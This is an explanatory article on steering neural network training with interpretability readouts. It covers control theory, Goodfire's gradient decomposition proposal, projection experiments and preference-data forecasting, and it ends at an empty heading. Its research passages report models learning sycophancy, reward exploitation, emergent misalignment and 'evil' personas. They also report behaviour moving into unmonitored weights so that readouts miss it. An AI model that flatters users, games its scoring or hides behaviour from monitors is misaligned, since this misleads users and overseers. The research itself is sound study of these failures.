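# Closed-loop and open-loop control of neural network training with interpretability readouts

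## What open-loop and closed-loop control are, and what feedback training already has

Closed-loop control of neural network training is a proposed way of building AI models in which engineers would measure what a model is learning during training and use the measurements to change what it learns next. The measurements would come from interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent and compute. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, made the proposal in February 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering, which is used to design thermostats, autopilots and cruise control. McGrath compared ordinary training to an open-loop system, which runs on settings chosen beforehand regardless of what happens along the way, but ordinary training already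 contains a good deal of feedback.

### The vocabulary of control

In control engineering, a system is anything whose behaviour over time depends on its inputs and its current state, such as a house with a furnace. The state is the information about the system at a given moment that, together with all later inputs, determines what it will do. For the house, this is roughly the temperature of the air and the walls. The output is the quantity the engineer wants to control, here the room temperature. A sensor (the thermometer in the thermostat) measures the output, and an actuator (the furnace) acts on it. The setpoint is the value the controller should bring the output to. Anything other than the actuator that changes the output is a disturbance, such as heat leaking through the walls on a cold night.

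*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a control textbook, classifies controllers by the information they use. An open-loop controller computes its action without measuring the output, while a closed-loop, or feedback, controller uses a measurement of the output to compute its action. A furnace on a timer is open-loop, so it burns for the same two hours on a mild night and a freezing one. It would still be open-loop if the timer followed an elaborate programme based on years of weather records.

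### A worked example

Take a system whose output y is the sum of the control input u and a disturbance d:

y = u + d

The target is r, and the system is subject to a disturbance d = 10 that the controller has no information about. An open-loop controller sets u = r, which would be exactly right if d were zero. The output is instead r + 10, and the error of 10 persists.

A feedback controller can start from the same guess and add a correction in proportion to the measured error, r − y:

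u = r + K(r − y)

The number K is the gain. Putting this into the first equation gives y = r + K(r − y) + d. Collecting terms gives (1 + K)(y − r) = d, so the miss is

y − r = d / (1 + K)

With K = 9, the error falls from 10 to 1. The controller uses only the error and doesn't need to identify the disturbance or its source. The textbook chapter gives a similar calculation for a car's cruise control. On a 1% slope, an open-loop controller set for 65 mph loses 5 mph. Feedback cuts that loss by a factor of 101, to about 0.05 mph.

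A very large K makes the system unstable if the measurement arrives late, even though the formula gives a smaller miss for a larger K. Suppose the controller acts on the previous moment's reading. Each miss is then 10 minus K times the one before, so with K = 9 a miss of 10 leads to −80, then 730, and the swings keep growing. The same effect can make a public-address system squeal when someone turns up the amplifier. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to another control textbook, lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback, along with the noise that a loop carries from its sensor into the system. It also notes that proportional correction alone does not force the error to zero, which is why a miss of 1 remained in the example above.

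A gentler rule cures both troubles in this small system. The controller keeps its last input and moves it by a fraction k of the current error:

next u = u + k(r − y)

Each step now multiplies the error by 1 − k. With k = 0.5, the error falls from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and on towards zero, even though the controller always uses the last reading. Engineers call this integral action, because the input becomes a running total of past errors. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, has the same form.

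Feedforward control measures or predicts the disturbance and corrects for it before the output changes. The university lecture slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* use the example of a boiler, where a controller measures the steam flowing out and adjusts the water flowing in before the water level changes. In the toy system, a feedforward controller that estimates d at 8 sets u = r − 8 and misses the target by 2. It can't correct this error because it doesn't measure y. Feedforward control depends on a good estimate and at least a crude model of how the disturbance acts, so engineers usually combine it with feedback. Adding feedback with K = 9 in the toy system reduces the error to 0.2.

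### What happens in a training step

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A training step begins with the model predicting each next token in a batch of text. A formula called the loss then scores the predictions. For a single token, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

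An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the calculation to find the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The process then repeats with the next batch. Most optimizers also store information about recent gradients to smooth the steps, so the state of a training run includes that information as well as the weights.

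Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining runs this step over a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, and may include fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The weights follow a gradient in every stage, but the source of the score differs.

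### Reading a network's internals

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. Many recognisable concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so that the further an activation points along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A direction or unit that corresponds to a concept in this way is called a feature.

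A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation vector x by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, such as activations from true and false statements, so a probe only detects a property they chose in advance.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second network that converts x into a much longer list of numbers f, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of x from that list. Its training minimises two things added together, the error in the rebuilt vector and a penalty on the total activity in f:

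‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty tends to make each entry of f specialise, and researchers or a language model label an entry by looking at the text that activates it.

The labels can make a network's representations look more discrete than they are. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath described a model that represents quantities along a helix. An SAE feature for "about five" responds weakly at three, more at four, most at five, and less at six. The SAE's features split one continuous curve into patches. This is a practical problem because an engineer who wants to change how a model handles all seven days of the week gains little from adjusting the feature for Monday.

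### The loops that already exist

Gradient descent is a feedback loop in the strict sense. To see this, return to y = u + d and take half the squared miss, ½(y − r)², as the loss. Its gradient with respect to u is y − r, so a gradient step with learning rate k is

next u = u − k(y − r)

which is the integral controller from the worked example, term for term. The learning rate acts as the gain, and in this system any rate above 2 makes the miss grow at every step. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) treats the general case: designing an optimization algorithm amounts to designing a controller that tracks a setpoint nobody knows in advance. Engineers also use the equivalence in the other direction. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) surveys methods that run optimization algorithms in closed loop with physical equipment.

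| Term | Heated house | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature of air and walls | Weights and the optimizer's memory |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Loss on the current batch, with its gradient |
| Actuator | Furnace | Weight update |
| Setpoint | Chosen room temperature | Weights with the lowest loss, unknown in advance |
| Disturbance | Heat escaping to the cold outside | Noise from the random choice of batch |

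Some researchers have added further controllers. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes optimizers that borrow the proportional, integral and derivative terms of an industrial controller to damp oscillations, and others that adjust the learning rate in response to the training loss as training proceeds. The same article calls training an "open-loop control design problem", but it treats the network's layers as the time steps and the weights as a control input to be designed for all the layers at once. This does not conflict with McGrath's description, in which the open loop runs over the steps of training.

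Engineers close a second loop by watching the run. The loss sometimes spikes, and a team can then return to a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and resume from there. The technical report *K2-V2* (2025) describes an automated form of this for an open language model. The team triggered rollbacks only for wide spikes, because narrow ones often correct themselves and every restart wastes computation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a later family of open models. In the first phase of its largest run, 69% of the spike episodes fell on stretches of training that the team later discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint; in the second phase the share was 35%. The size of the gradient was a warning sign only in the last ten steps before a spike, which leaves very little time to act before the damage.

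*Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) presents software that lets a person or an AI agent intervene in a training run without stopping it. The person or agent watches the loss and the size of the gradient, and sends commands that take effect at the next gradient step. The commands can change the learning rate, replace or reweight the training data, or branch off from an earlier checkpoint. In the first case study, an expert fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and adjusted the learning rate while watching the curves. The resulting model had a lower loss on held-out text than one trained with a learning rate that fell linearly from 0.00001 to zero. A better schedule chosen in advance might have closed that gap.

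The second study started the same task at a learning rate of 0.005, which is 500 times too high by the standard of the first. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini model received a summary of the logs and chose to double the rate, halve it or leave it unchanged. The model lowered the rate, and the run recovered. The comparison run kept the excessive rate throughout, so the experiment shows that such a loop can work but provides little evidence about whether it does better than a competent engineer.

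The third study used training data as the actuator. NeuralOS is a model that imitates a computer desktop by predicting the next screen image. Over 14 days, the researchers collected 746 recordings of people using it online and added them to a fine-tuning run already under way. Attempts to open Firefox usually failed before this and typically succeeded afterwards, though the evidence is example screens, not a measured success rate. Even so, the study is a clear exception to the picture of training data as fixed once a run starts.

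*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) describes a controller that checks every update without a human. The controller computes the loss that a proposed update would give on 16 fixed held-out examples and subtracts a running average of earlier accepted readings. If the difference is within a tolerance ε, the update stands. Otherwise, the controller restores the last accepted weights and optimizer state. The experiments tested it on a small image classifier and a small character-level transformer, in 250-step runs with 20 random seeds. To force a failure, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten consecutive steps. The controller recovered from these updates, but Or chose the shock for its severity and does not present it as typical of failures in practice.

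Or also proves that no accepted update can leave the reading more than ε above the running average. This guarantee is limited because the average moves with the accepted readings, so the reading can still worsen slowly as long as no single step breaks the limit.

Post-training adds feedback on what the model writes. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback in control terms. The language model is the plant, meaning the system being controlled. A reward model, which is a separate network trained to imitate human preferences, supplies the feedback signal, and the learning algorithm updates the weights in response. Laboratories also use feedback between training runs when they evaluate a model, change the data or the objective, and train again. McGrath calls this "guess-and-check". This feedback is slow and expensive because each correction takes a whole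 training run.

### What remains open

A loop is closed only with respect to the thing its sensor measures. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, a position paper arguing that AI alignment needs formal control theory, has a toy model that makes this easy to see. The weights w are the state, the optimizer's update u is the control, and random noise ξ from the choice of batch is the disturbance:

next w = w − u + ξ

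A second equation defines an output y, such as a toxicity score, as a fixed linear combination of the network's weights plus measurement noise. The controller is meant to keep y near a target. Perrier assumes that the coefficients of this combination are known. For a real network, nobody has this second equation, and training runs use whatever measurements are available.

Training already has feedback from the loss, the size of the gradient, the reward and the scores on evaluations. If a model is fine-tuned on customer-service replies that are accurate but also flatter the customer, learning the product facts and learning the flattery both lower the loss, because both make the replies more probable. The gradient therefore pushes the model towards both. A held-out set of similar replies will not separate the two, because those replies also flatter. A test for flattery might, if someone thinks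 to run one, but by then the model has already learned to flatter.

Ordinary training is therefore open-loop in a fairly specific respect. During the run, engineers do not measure which internal features and computations a batch is strengthening, or how the change will generalise to inputs unlike the training data, so they cannot use that information to correct the next update. McGrath writes in his essay that "We have no way to steer during the training process itself", which is too strong as a general statement because engineers do roll back runs and adjust learning rates partway through. His more careful wording, that training is "usually more like" an open loop, is accurate once one specifies which quantities go unmeasured.

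Zhang and colleagues suggest, as future work, tracking how much a network's internal values vary across examples to catch units that have stopped responding. This comes close to the missing sensor because it would measure internals during training, but it would show whether the network is working properly, not what it has learned.

In the interview, McGrath said that closed-loop control needs both an observation system and a control system, and he gave inoculation prompting as an example of control without observation. Trainers who expect a model to exploit flaws in its scoring tell it in the prompt that doing so is allowed. The exploit then no longer goes against the model's instructions, so training does less to teach a general habit of ignoring instructions. The technique changes what the model learns, but McGrath counts it as open-loop because trainers use the same prompt whatever the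 data contains. A laboratory that inspects the features of every checkpoint but changes nothing in response has observation without control. Even with both systems, a laboratory would correct the wrong thing if its readings were wrong.

### Steering a finished model

Work on steering language models often concerns a different loop, which acts while a finished model is answering. In activation steering, researchers average a model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this difference to the activations as the model runs. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that several common versions behave like proportional controllers, with the network's layers treated as time steps. Like the controller with K = 9, these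 versions never remove all of the error. Adding integral and derivative terms reduces the error that remains.

None of this changes the weights. Removing the vector restores the original model, including whatever it learned in training. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues classify such methods as test-time alignment, meaning external controllers around a fixed network, and note that they avoid the expense of further training. Adding the same vector during training has a different effect. It changes the activations from which backpropagation computes the gradient, and therefore the weight update, whose effect remains after the vector is removed.

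## Goodfire's proposal: reading a gradient and choosing what to learn from it

McGrath's proposal, set out in Goodfire's essay of February 2026, would use interpretability tools during each training step to show which features a piece of data is about to strengthen or weaken, before the weights change. An algorithm would then keep some of those changes and drop the rest. A language model would choose which to keep, guided by a written description of how the finished model should behave. Goodfire calls this intentional design. Eric Ho had used the phrase earlier, in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, to mean the deliberate engineering of a model's internals in general, of which control over training was one part.

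McGrath wants to solve the problem shown in the customer-service example, that a dataset teaches more than its makers intend. A model trained on worked sums may also pick up the author's favourite phrases, memorise some strings word for word, and link concepts that merely happened to appear together. Developers now guess at the unwanted lessons and add enough varied data to counteract them. In reinforcement learning they can't read the data in advance, because the model produces it during training. McGrath would rather inspect each lesson as it arrives. He expects this to work first in post-training, when most of a model's features have already formed and the tools can read them.

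### Splitting a gradient into named parts

McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

The decomposition starts with a forward pass over the text. At one layer, a sparse autoencoder lists the features active at each token, each with an activation a and a fixed direction d in the residual stream. Backpropagation then gives the gradient g with respect to the activations at that layer, rather than the weights, with one vector per token.

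The inner product of d and g measures how far the two vectors point the same way. McGrath multiplies it by the feature's activation and averages over the T tokens of the text:

score = (1/T) Σ aₜ ⟨d, −gₜ⟩

The minus sign is a convention; the essay gives the formula in words, in a footnote, and doesn't specify the sign. Training moves against the gradient, so with the minus sign, a positive score means that training on the text strengthens the feature. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention for a similar measurement. Without the minus sign, every score changes sign, and an engineer who confused the two conventions would strengthen the features they meant to suppress.

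In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions. The pirate feature has the vector (1, 0), the arithmetic feature has (0, 1), and the text has three tokens.

| Token | −g | Pirate activation | Pirate term | Arithmetic activation | Arithmetic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arr | (0.5, 0) | 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| be | (0.3, 0.2) | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| seven | (−0.1, 0.6) | 1 | −0.1 | 3 | 1.8 |
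| **Average** | | | **0.83** | | **0.67** |

Both scores are positive, so training on this text would strengthen both features, and pirate speech slightly more. Turning the pirate feature up by 1% at all three tokens would lower the total loss on the text by about 0.025, which is 1% of the sum of the pirate terms.

A feature that is inactive at a token adds nothing to the score at that token, however strongly the gradient favors it, so the score can't show that training on a text would activate a new feature. The score also describes how the activations on one text should change, but training changes weights that all texts share. A high score for pirate speech is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to a question about tax law. McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky".

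Even so, the reading can reveal lessons that nobody chose to teach. In the essay's decomposition, the pirate features appear alongside features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

Grant and colleagues, who work at Goodfire and at MATS, a research training programme, tested whether such readings matter for what a model learns. They measured the cosine between −g and a persona vector, which is a steering vector built from answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite. They covered six traits, including pirate speech, but most of their experiments used an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. On evil training text with a neutral prompt, the cosine was positive, as hoped, but averaged only 0.0145, so nearly all of the gradient lay outside the persona vector's direction.

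When they forced the sign of this component during training, the model acquired either more or less of the trait, in line with the sign, so the component is causally relevant. They describe it as one effect among others, because a prompt-based defence still protected the model after they removed the component.

### A judge with a constitution

The decomposition only becomes useful when someone decides which parts to keep. A user who says "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" identifies the fault, whereas a low reward only shows that something about the answer was bad. The feature labels would connect this complaint to the gradient, since the update could leave out changes to any feature whose label mentions pirates. McGrath concedes that a developer could fix this fault in other ways, such as with matched pairs of pirate and plain solutions. He claims that intentional design would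 do it example by example, without extra data.

For alignment, McGrath replaces the user with a language model given a constitution, a document describing the character the developer wants. This judge would examine what the model being trained is about to learn from each input and decide what that model should generalise from it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also relies on written principles, but it uses them as an external source of training signal, whereas McGrath's judge would intervene in backpropagation itself.

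In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he imagined a constitution requiring a maximally truth-seeking model, from which the judge could infer that the model shouldn't learn sycophancy (flattering or giving way to the user) from its preference data. But sycophancy and ordinary helpfulness almost certainly both depend on the ability to work out what another person thinks and wants. A judge that rejected every update to this ability would ruin the model. It would have to reject only the updates that train the model to use this ability for sycophancy, and a list of features and scores doesn't show which features feed into which.

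The judge also requires extra computation. McGrath said the overhead is small for some techniques and substantial for others, and he hopes faster learning will make up for it. If a model learned from one example what now takes a hundred, a developer could use a hundred times as much computation on each example without increasing the total. This gain is hypothetical, and neither the essay nor the interview reports an experiment with such a judge.

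The nearest published experiment comes from a later Goodfire paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with the condition also had a chest drain and no other patient did, so the classifier could succeed by detecting the drain. A language model described what each of 120 sparse autoencoder features highlighted in the images and scored how likely each feature was to be a spurious cue. The researchers then penalised the classifier for relying on directions built from the high-scoring features.

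They measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of condition and drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3% and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. With the language model's choices, several versions of the penalty matched or beat the balanced figure. The language model's choices are encouraging, but the classifier's accuracy is less so, since 56% is barely better than guessing between two answers. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one X-ray changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also built the directions from images they had already balanced for drains, which requires some outside knowledge of the shortcut. The language model made its choices once, before training, whereas McGrath's judge would make them at every update.

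Feature labels may be less reliable than the pirate example suggests. Fel and colleagues also studied OLMo 3, an open language model that becomes more sycophantic during preference training. A language model that read the training answers flagged fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than preferred. The researchers had a vector that reliably made the model sycophantic when they added it to the activations, but automatic labels based on the text that most activated the vector mainly described formatting and sequence boundaries. A judge working from labels like these would probably not have blocked the sycophancy.

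### Why deleting the unwanted part fails

The obvious way to act on a decomposed gradient is to subtract the unwanted part, an operation called projection. McGrath warns in the essay that this fails, and a model with two weights is enough to see why. Let w1 + w2 be how strongly the model talks like a pirate, and suppose the data calls for a strength of 1:

loss = (w1 + w2 − 1)² / 2

Both weights start at 0, where the gradient for each, w1 + w2 − 1, is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step takes both weights to 0.5, and the behaviour is fully learned.

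Now suppose an engineer has identified w1 as the pirate weight and deletes its part of every gradient. w1 stays at 0, while the other weight moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and on towards 1. The model ends up talking like a pirate exactly as much as it would have without the deletion, only a few steps later. The whole behaviour sits in the unmonitored weight, so a readout of w1 would show no pirate speech.

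This is integral action again, with the blocked weight as another disturbance for the training loop to overcome. Real networks have many more ways around a block. McGrath said in the interview that the components that support pirate speech are spread all over the model, and if someone projects the gradient out halfway through, later components can learn the behaviour instead.

Fel and colleagues prove a fuller version for a small linear network. An encoder turns the input into activations, a fixed projection P removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature, and a readout with weights w makes the prediction. Let x be the value of the unwanted feature and δ the prediction error on each example. The encoder's weights on the unwanted feature then change at the rate

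−(Pw) E(δx)

where E(δx) is the average of the error times the feature. Once the projection has removed the feature, the predictions lack whatever it used to contribute. The error is then correlated with the feature, so the average isn't zero. The encoder therefore starts to write the feature back at once, along Pw, which is the direction the readout already uses for the wanted features. In a simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and one coordinate of what the readout received rose from 0.02 to 0.61. This projection is stricter than McGrath's example, because it acts on the activations themselves and nothing can pass along the removed direction. The feature came back anyway.

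An independent experiment had more mixed results. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a known failure of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf found a small set of directions in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one, then tried removing them during fine-tuning.

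Removing these directions from the weight gradient had almost no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned against 26.7% in the comparison. Rerouting could explain this result, but so could a gradient that had little in those directions to begin with. Removing the same directions from the activations on every forward pass cut the rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect.

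That second result looks like a counterexample to the idea that training always finds a way round a projection. But the intervention failed as a way of choosing what to learn, because it kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data as well as the misalignment. The runs were also of fixed length and on one model, and it is unclear whether the misalignment would have returned with more training.

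### Not fighting backprop

McGrath's principle for avoiding this failure is "not fighting backprop", which in the two-weight model means changing the loss. Training stops where the gradient it follows is zero. With w1 blocked, that happens only where w1 + w2 = 1, so the full behaviour is present wherever training stops. To get a different result, the new loss must have a zero gradient at a point where the behaviour is absent.

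One way is to supply the behaviour from outside while training runs. Add a fixed amount b to the output:

loss = (w1 + w2 + b − 1)² / 2

With b = 1, the loss is zero from the start and neither weight moves, so when the engineer removes b after training, the model has learned no pirate speech. With b = 0.8, the weights learn the missing 0.2. With b = 1.5, they learn −0.5, so training on pirate text leaves the model less pirate-like than it was before. The essay also raises this possibility. Preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning, and inoculation prompting both supply the trait from outside in roughly this way.

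Another way is to add a penalty on the behaviour, λ(w1 + w2)²/2. Training then settles at w1 + w2 = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 9 leaves a tenth of the behaviour. The penalty has to cover the whole behaviour, because if it applies only to w1, w2 learns all of it, as it did under deletion.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, made the same distinction in the interview when the host described the method as blocking updates. He said the aim was to reshape the loss so that its gradient no longer points towards the unwanted representations.

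Critics doubted that this avoids the problem. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum thread that followed the essay, a commenter argued that choosing among the components of a gradient helps only if one knows every component and reads each one correctly. The commenter argued that nobody can do this, so training pressure shifts to whatever remains unknown.

The two-weight model confirms this for any method that works through a list of components, because a component left off the list learns the whole behaviour. The offset b instead cancels the error itself, so unlisted weights stop moving too. Its weakness is that it must supply the right amount of the unwanted behaviour and nothing else. A pirate vector that also carried some arithmetic would stop the model from learning that arithmetic.

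Grant and colleagues saw this kind of side effect when they wrote every "evil" training answer in capital letters. At settings chosen to preserve at least half of the capitals, both defences cut the evil score from 91.9 to below 40 out of 100, but they also weakened the harmless habit of writing in capitals, reducing the share of capitals from 99% to just over half.

### What Goodfire published and what it withheld

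In the essay, McGrath publishes the decomposition but withholds the algorithm that selects from it. He writes that "there are algorithms that allow this" and names four published methods as inspiration, including preventative steering and gradient routing. He doesn't say which algorithm would keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate speech, and he reports no training run with that result.

In the interview he gave two reasons for withholding details. Goodfire wanted to be able to back out if the methods turned out to be dangerous, which it couldn't do after publishing everything but the last step. The other reason was commercial, since Goodfire sells this kind of work, and Balsam said contracts start in the seven figures. McGrath also said that, given what is currently understood, nobody should use these methods to train a frontier model. The caution may be sensible, but it prevents outsiders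 from testing the central claim.

Goodfire's list of publications up to June 2026 includes work on turning internal features into rewards, tracing behaviours back to training data, and predicting what a dataset will teach. None of the titles mentions the missing algorithm. The November paper by Fel and colleagues describes a way to choose what a model relies on, but doesn't present it as the method McGrath had in mind.

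Goodfire's method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. At a chosen layer, the method measures how much the model's output depends on a concept's direction, squares the result, and multiplies it by a strength λ. The concept may stay in the activations as long as the output doesn't depend on it.

The main test used pictures of birds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the image model, DINOv2, could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. On the worst combination of bird and background, the model scored 51.6% after ordinary training. With the whole network trainable and the penalty on its last layer, the different versions of the method scored between 93% and 97.7%. To find the background's direction, the researchers used 64 birds that they had pasted onto both backgrounds. The method therefore needs someone to name the shortcut and supply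 examples that isolate it.

In Goodfire's own experiments on sycophancy in OLMo 3, one version of the penalty kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved nearly all of the benchmark gains. That version also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data and several other versions of the penalty did little better than training more gently. The researchers aren't sure why one version works and similar ones fail, but they suspect that the successful one changes the gradient's direction strongly enough to matter.

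Other groups have worked on parts of the problem. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) presents a way to choose, without relying on labels, which features to block when fine-tuning might cause broad misalignment. The method selects only features that produce misalignment when turned up in the original model and reduce it when turned down in a misaligned model. Passing both tests is better evidence that a feature matters than a label is, though the forum objection about unlisted components still applies.

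*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, used a reading much like McGrath's to choose whole training examples. The researchers projected a small model's gradients onto sparse autoencoder features, kept the mathematics problems with strong gradients that didn't duplicate one another, and added the problems that the small model always failed. They then used feature activations to help order and batch the problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 49.5% to 52.6%, and the model reached a target accuracy in 42% fewer steps.

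Some of that gain comes from the ordering and batching, which don't use the gradient readings. The method computes everything once, before training, so it is open-loop. It shows that feature-level gradients contain useful information about data, but it can only include or exclude whole examples, so it can't train on a text's good arithmetic without also training on its pirate speech.

### The missing pieces

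In the essay, McGrath lists what intentional design still lacks. Better tools for reading weights are high on the list, because sparse autoencoders describe activations but training changes weights. He points to parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components. Goodfire says the components must add up to the original model, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. A later version from Goodfire tests the components more strictly by removing many at once, including combinations chosen to do the most damage, and requiring the network to behave as before.

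*Gradient Atoms* (2026) computes one weight gradient for each training document and corrects for the loss being far more sensitive to some weight directions than to others. It then looks for a small set of recurring parts that can be combined to rebuild the gradients. The best of these parts correspond to recognisable behaviours. Unlike McGrath's score, this method doesn't need a pre-made dictionary of features, so it could in principle detect a lesson that such a dictionary doesn't include.

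Long rollouts in reinforcement learning are a separate difficulty. A model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward, and backpropagation can't pass through the random sampling of each token. The number of possible rollouts is enormous, and each one produces far more internal data than anyone has learned to interpret. McGrath says that little work exists on this problem.

He thinks drifting meanings are perhaps the hardest problem. Training changes the features that the tools were built to read, so a direction that meant "pirate" at the start may mean something else a thousand steps later. Fel and colleagues saw this in the bird experiment. When they kept penalising the background's original direction, the network began to represent the background along a new one. Measuring the direction again every 50 steps let the penalty follow this change, and accuracy on the worst group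 rose from about 85% to 95%. This is a good reason to close the loop, since the measurement taken at the start no longer matched how the network represented the background.

Repeating the measurement during training doesn't make deletion work, though. In a small artificial network, the same researchers removed an unwanted feature by projection and refitted the projection as training went on. With 20 steps or more between refits, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a simple linear probe could read, and each new projection also destroyed some of the wanted features. With 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe found almost nothing, yet the network kept using the feature at close to full accuracy. It had stored the feature in combination with the wanted ones, where only a nonlinear probe could find it. The frequently refitted projection was a closed loop with a working sensor and actuator,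 and it still didn't stop the network from using the feature, although the experiment used only one tiny network and one random seed.

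## Predicting what preference data will teach the Olmo model

McGrath wants to choose which lessons a model learns at every training step. Goodfire has published a less ambitious method, used before training begins. Its researchers run a preference dataset through a model, compare the features in the preferred answers with those in the rejected ones, and forecast which behaviours training will strengthen. A developer can then edit the data or adjust the loss. *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) is Goodfire's own account of the method, which it is building into Silico, its platform for model developers.

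Most of the experiments use data from Olmo 3, the open language model that became more sycophantic in Fel and colleagues' experiments. Ai2, the research institute behind Olmo, publishes the model's training data, intermediate checkpoints and recipes, so outsiders can repeat one stage of training and change only one thing. Olmo's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs of answers.

### Chosen and rejected answers

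Each item in Dolci has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by comparing it with a frozen copy from before this stage. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β [log(p⁺/p₀⁺) − log(p⁻/p₀⁻)])

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, and p₀⁺ and p₀⁻ are the frozen copy's. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The margin, in square brackets, grows as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

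At the start, the margin is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 2, a margin of 1 raises σ to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13. The pair's gradient is proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.12 as the model learns the preference.

This loss doesn't depend on why an answer won, so DPO can teach unintended habits, just as the flattering customer-service replies did. Ai2 added to the problem by basing part of Dolci on delta learning. In this recipe, described in RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, a small model writes the chosen answer and an even smaller one writes the rejected answer. A label may therefore reflect only which model was stronger. If the weaker model refused a dangerous request and the stronger one complied, training on the pair rewards compliance, regardless of what Ai2 intended.

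### Comparing the answers before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) began with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which they had fine-tuned on Ai2's example answers but not yet on preferences. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations. The main text places the autoencoder at layer 24, but the appendix places it at layer 20. For each preference pair, they recorded how often each feature was active in the chosen answer and in the rejected one. Because a sparse autoencoder often splits one concept among several features, they grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters.

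Each pair then gets a score on each cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the cluster's features. If a refusal cluster has ten features, and six pass the 1% threshold only in the rejected answer while the other four pass it in neither, the pair scores −0.6, so training on it should make refusals less common.

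An average over the whole dataset wouldn't show where this happens, so the researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either answer. The sorting ignores which answer won, because otherwise a one-sided preference within a group would only reflect how they had formed the group. For each group and each feature cluster, they subtracted the average score outside the group from the average inside. If refusal averages −0.4 among stories about crime and −0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.3. The subtraction removes dataset-wide effects, such as chosen answers activating more features because they are longer.

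The researchers kept a result only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data. Goodfire has put these results in a public viewer. Each forecast is linked to a particular group of pairs, so a developer can read the examples behind it. The researchers also built a version that starts from a kind of prompt and compares its chosen and rejected answers. This version can find rarer patterns, often in groups that make up about 0.1% of the data.

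### How well the forecast matched

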